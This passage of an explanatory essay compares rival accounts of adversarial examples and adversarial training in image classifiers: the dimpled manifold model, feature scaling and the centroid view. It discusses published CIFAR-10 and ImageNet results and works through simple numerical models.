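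Tsipras and colleagues also prove a version of the threshold result for their model, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones. Adversarial training of a linear SVM sets the weights on all the weak features to zero. The SVM is then as accurate as the reliable feature alone, for example 95%, with or without an attack.

### Deeper dimples

Shamir and colleagues predict that adversarial training changes the boundary much less. Suppose a dimple passes a distance h below a cat image. The attack moves the image down by 2h, which puts it h beyond the boundary. The new boundary has to pass below this adversarial example too, so the dimple becomes about 2h deeper, or three times as deep as before. Deeper dimples take longer to form and need sharper bends, so the boundary may miss small clusters of images, which would lower the network's clean accuracy.

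In their 2022 revision, Shamir and colleagues add that the clinging phase should hardly change, because adversarial examples lie so close to the manifold. They contrast this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the network learns to use different features. In a three-dimensional simulation, Shamir's group trained two networks from the same starting weights, and the one trained on adversarial examples formed deeper dimples.

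The simulation shows that this can happen, but it doesn't easily explain a result from Ilyas and colleagues. They built pictures from a robust network's features, and ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, even though no adversarial examples pushed its boundary away from the data. Shamir and colleagues could reply that the new pictures form a different manifold, but that would mean the choice of features in the pictures does matter.

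### The vanishing gap

The 2021 version of the dimpled manifold paper also uses adversarial training to argue against the centroid account. Suppose the boundary lies halfway between a cluster of cats and a cluster of guacamoles, and attacks move images from each cluster across it toward the other. A new network is then trained on the original and adversarial images with their correct labels. The two expanded clusters now meet in the middle, which seems to leave no gap for the new boundary. Shamir and colleagues call this the "vanishing gap mystery". In their model, the cats move down and the guacamoles move up, so the horizontal gap between them stays open. The 2022 revision no longer lists the puzzle.

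The argument works if the classes differ only in the direction of the attack, as Tanay and Griffin's half-black and half-white pictures do. Once an attack has moved one of these pictures to the boundary, no training could enable a network to tell which class it came from, but people couldn't tell either.

The feature-scaling account implies another answer. In the shape and texture example, an attack of length 0.2 on texture moves the class means from (5, 0.1) and (−5, −0.1) to (5, −0.1) and (−5, 0.1). Each class now has both textures, so texture no longer separates them. The shapes are still 10 apart, and a boundary at a shape of zero is 5 away from all four points. The attack moves the two classes in opposite directions here too, so a shear doesn't require a boundary that stays close to a manifold. Classifying by shape alone lowers accuracy to about 84%.

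An attack nearly parallel to the line between the centroids can still leave a gap. In the model with 10,000 weak features, the attack is only 17° from that line and makes the weak features useless, but the reliable feature still separates 95% of the inputs. The vanishing gap therefore rules out only the strictest centroid claim, that the attack runs along the one direction that separates the classes.

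The results of Tsipras and colleagues on CIFAR-10 look more like a gradually narrowing gap. Their ordinary network classified 92.20% of clean pictures correctly.

| L-infinity limit | Ordinary network under attack | Adversarially trained network, clean pictures | Adversarially trained network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

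Under feature scaling, clean accuracy would fall because the network loses more features as the limit rises. The dimpled manifold model would attribute the fall to deeper dimples, so the table isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Perturbations that resemble the target class

Tsipras and colleagues also found that the gradients of the loss at clean images looked like noise in ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features in adversarially trained ones. When PGD was allowed large enough perturbations, the adversarial examples for the robust networks showed clear characteristics of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class. Those for the ordinary networks still looked like noisy versions of the original images.

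The perturbations were allowed to be much larger than in training. The limit on their L2 norm was 4.7 on CIFAR-10, fifteen times the training limit of 0.314, and 40 instead of 1 on Restricted ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues accept that such changes can alter a picture's true class. The size of the perturbations doesn't explain the difference between the networks, since both kinds of network had the same limit. But the gradients are better evidence about small attacks, because they describe how a network responds to very small changes to the picture. Both findings rest on visual comparison, and Tsipras and colleagues call their work on the gradients exploratory.

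*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes a classifier trained on PGD examples so that its gradients can steer an image generator toward recognisable features of a chosen class.

The linear account doesn't predict that the perturbed images would resemble another class. If training only shrank every gradient by a constant factor, the perturbations would look the same as before. The centroid account does better, because the threshold rule concentrates a linear classifier's weights on the pixels whose class averages differ most. But adding the difference between two blurred averages to a photograph would hardly make it look convincingly like another class.

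In the feature-scaling explanation, a network trained on adversarial examples loses most of its sensitivity to features that differ over small distances, so an attacker has to change the large-scale features that people also use.

Shamir and colleagues explain the resemblance by the depth of the dimples. Deeper dimples increase the distance to the boundary off the manifold but hardly change the distance along it, so the gradient turns toward the manifold. Their CIFAR-10 attacks allow a rough estimate of how far it turns. The attacks had a norm ratio R of 5.59, so the off-manifold slope was about 5.5 times the on-manifold slope. If the dimples become three times as deep and the scores on the manifold stay the same, the off-manifold slope falls to a third of its value. R then falls to about 2.1, and the on-manifold share of the perturbation's squared length rises from 3% to 23%.

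They also point out that attacks confined to the manifold produce visible features of the target class even in ordinary networks, so those features were there before adversarial training. Feature scaling gives a similar account. In the shape and texture example, training against an attacker sharply cuts the weight on texture but leaves the weight on shape unchanged. In both accounts, training removes a sensitivity that had hidden the visible features. The accounts differ on whether what training removes carried information about the class, and the experiments with wrong labels suggest that at least some of it did.

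### Robustness and dimension

Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has fewer dimensions when the network is more robust. In a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, compared with about 3,060 in an ordinary network. Samples from the sets still looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples were recognisable as these animals. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same downward trend.

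They argue that reliance on non-robust features can't explain this, because the whole set shrinks in dimension and the network doesn't merely ignore certain features. But a shift toward coarse features could have the same effect. In samples from ordinary networks, coarse and fine patterns vary equally. As robustness rises, more of the variation is in coarse patterns, as in photographs. This shift alone lowers the participation ratio. For independent patterns in a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale picture, leaving out overall brightness, the ratio is 1,023 if all patterns have equal variance, about 570 if the variance is inversely proportional to spatial frequency, and about 70 if it is inversely proportional to the frequency squared.

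The search for samples, which starts from random noise, may also account for part of the drop. The noise lies a distance of about 16 from the centre of the cube, and the search has to move it a distance of up to about 24 to reach the sets with the lowest dimensions.

Another measurement fits both feature scaling and deeper dimples less well. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in photographs. The alignment rose with robustness, but even for the most robust networks it was only slightly better than chance. One would expect closer alignment if robust networks rely on the variation that people see. The comparison tests both accounts only indirectly, because it doesn't measure the gradients at photographs. A more direct test would compare those gradients with the image manifold and with the differences between class averages, before and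 after adversarial training.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven directions, out of 784, that account for much of the effect of adversarial perturbations on MNIST. Removing these directions from the perturbations reduces their effect by about two thirds, while removing seven random directions reduces it by almost nothing. The differences between the ten class averages span at most nine directions, so comparing that span with the seven directions would test the centroid account directly.
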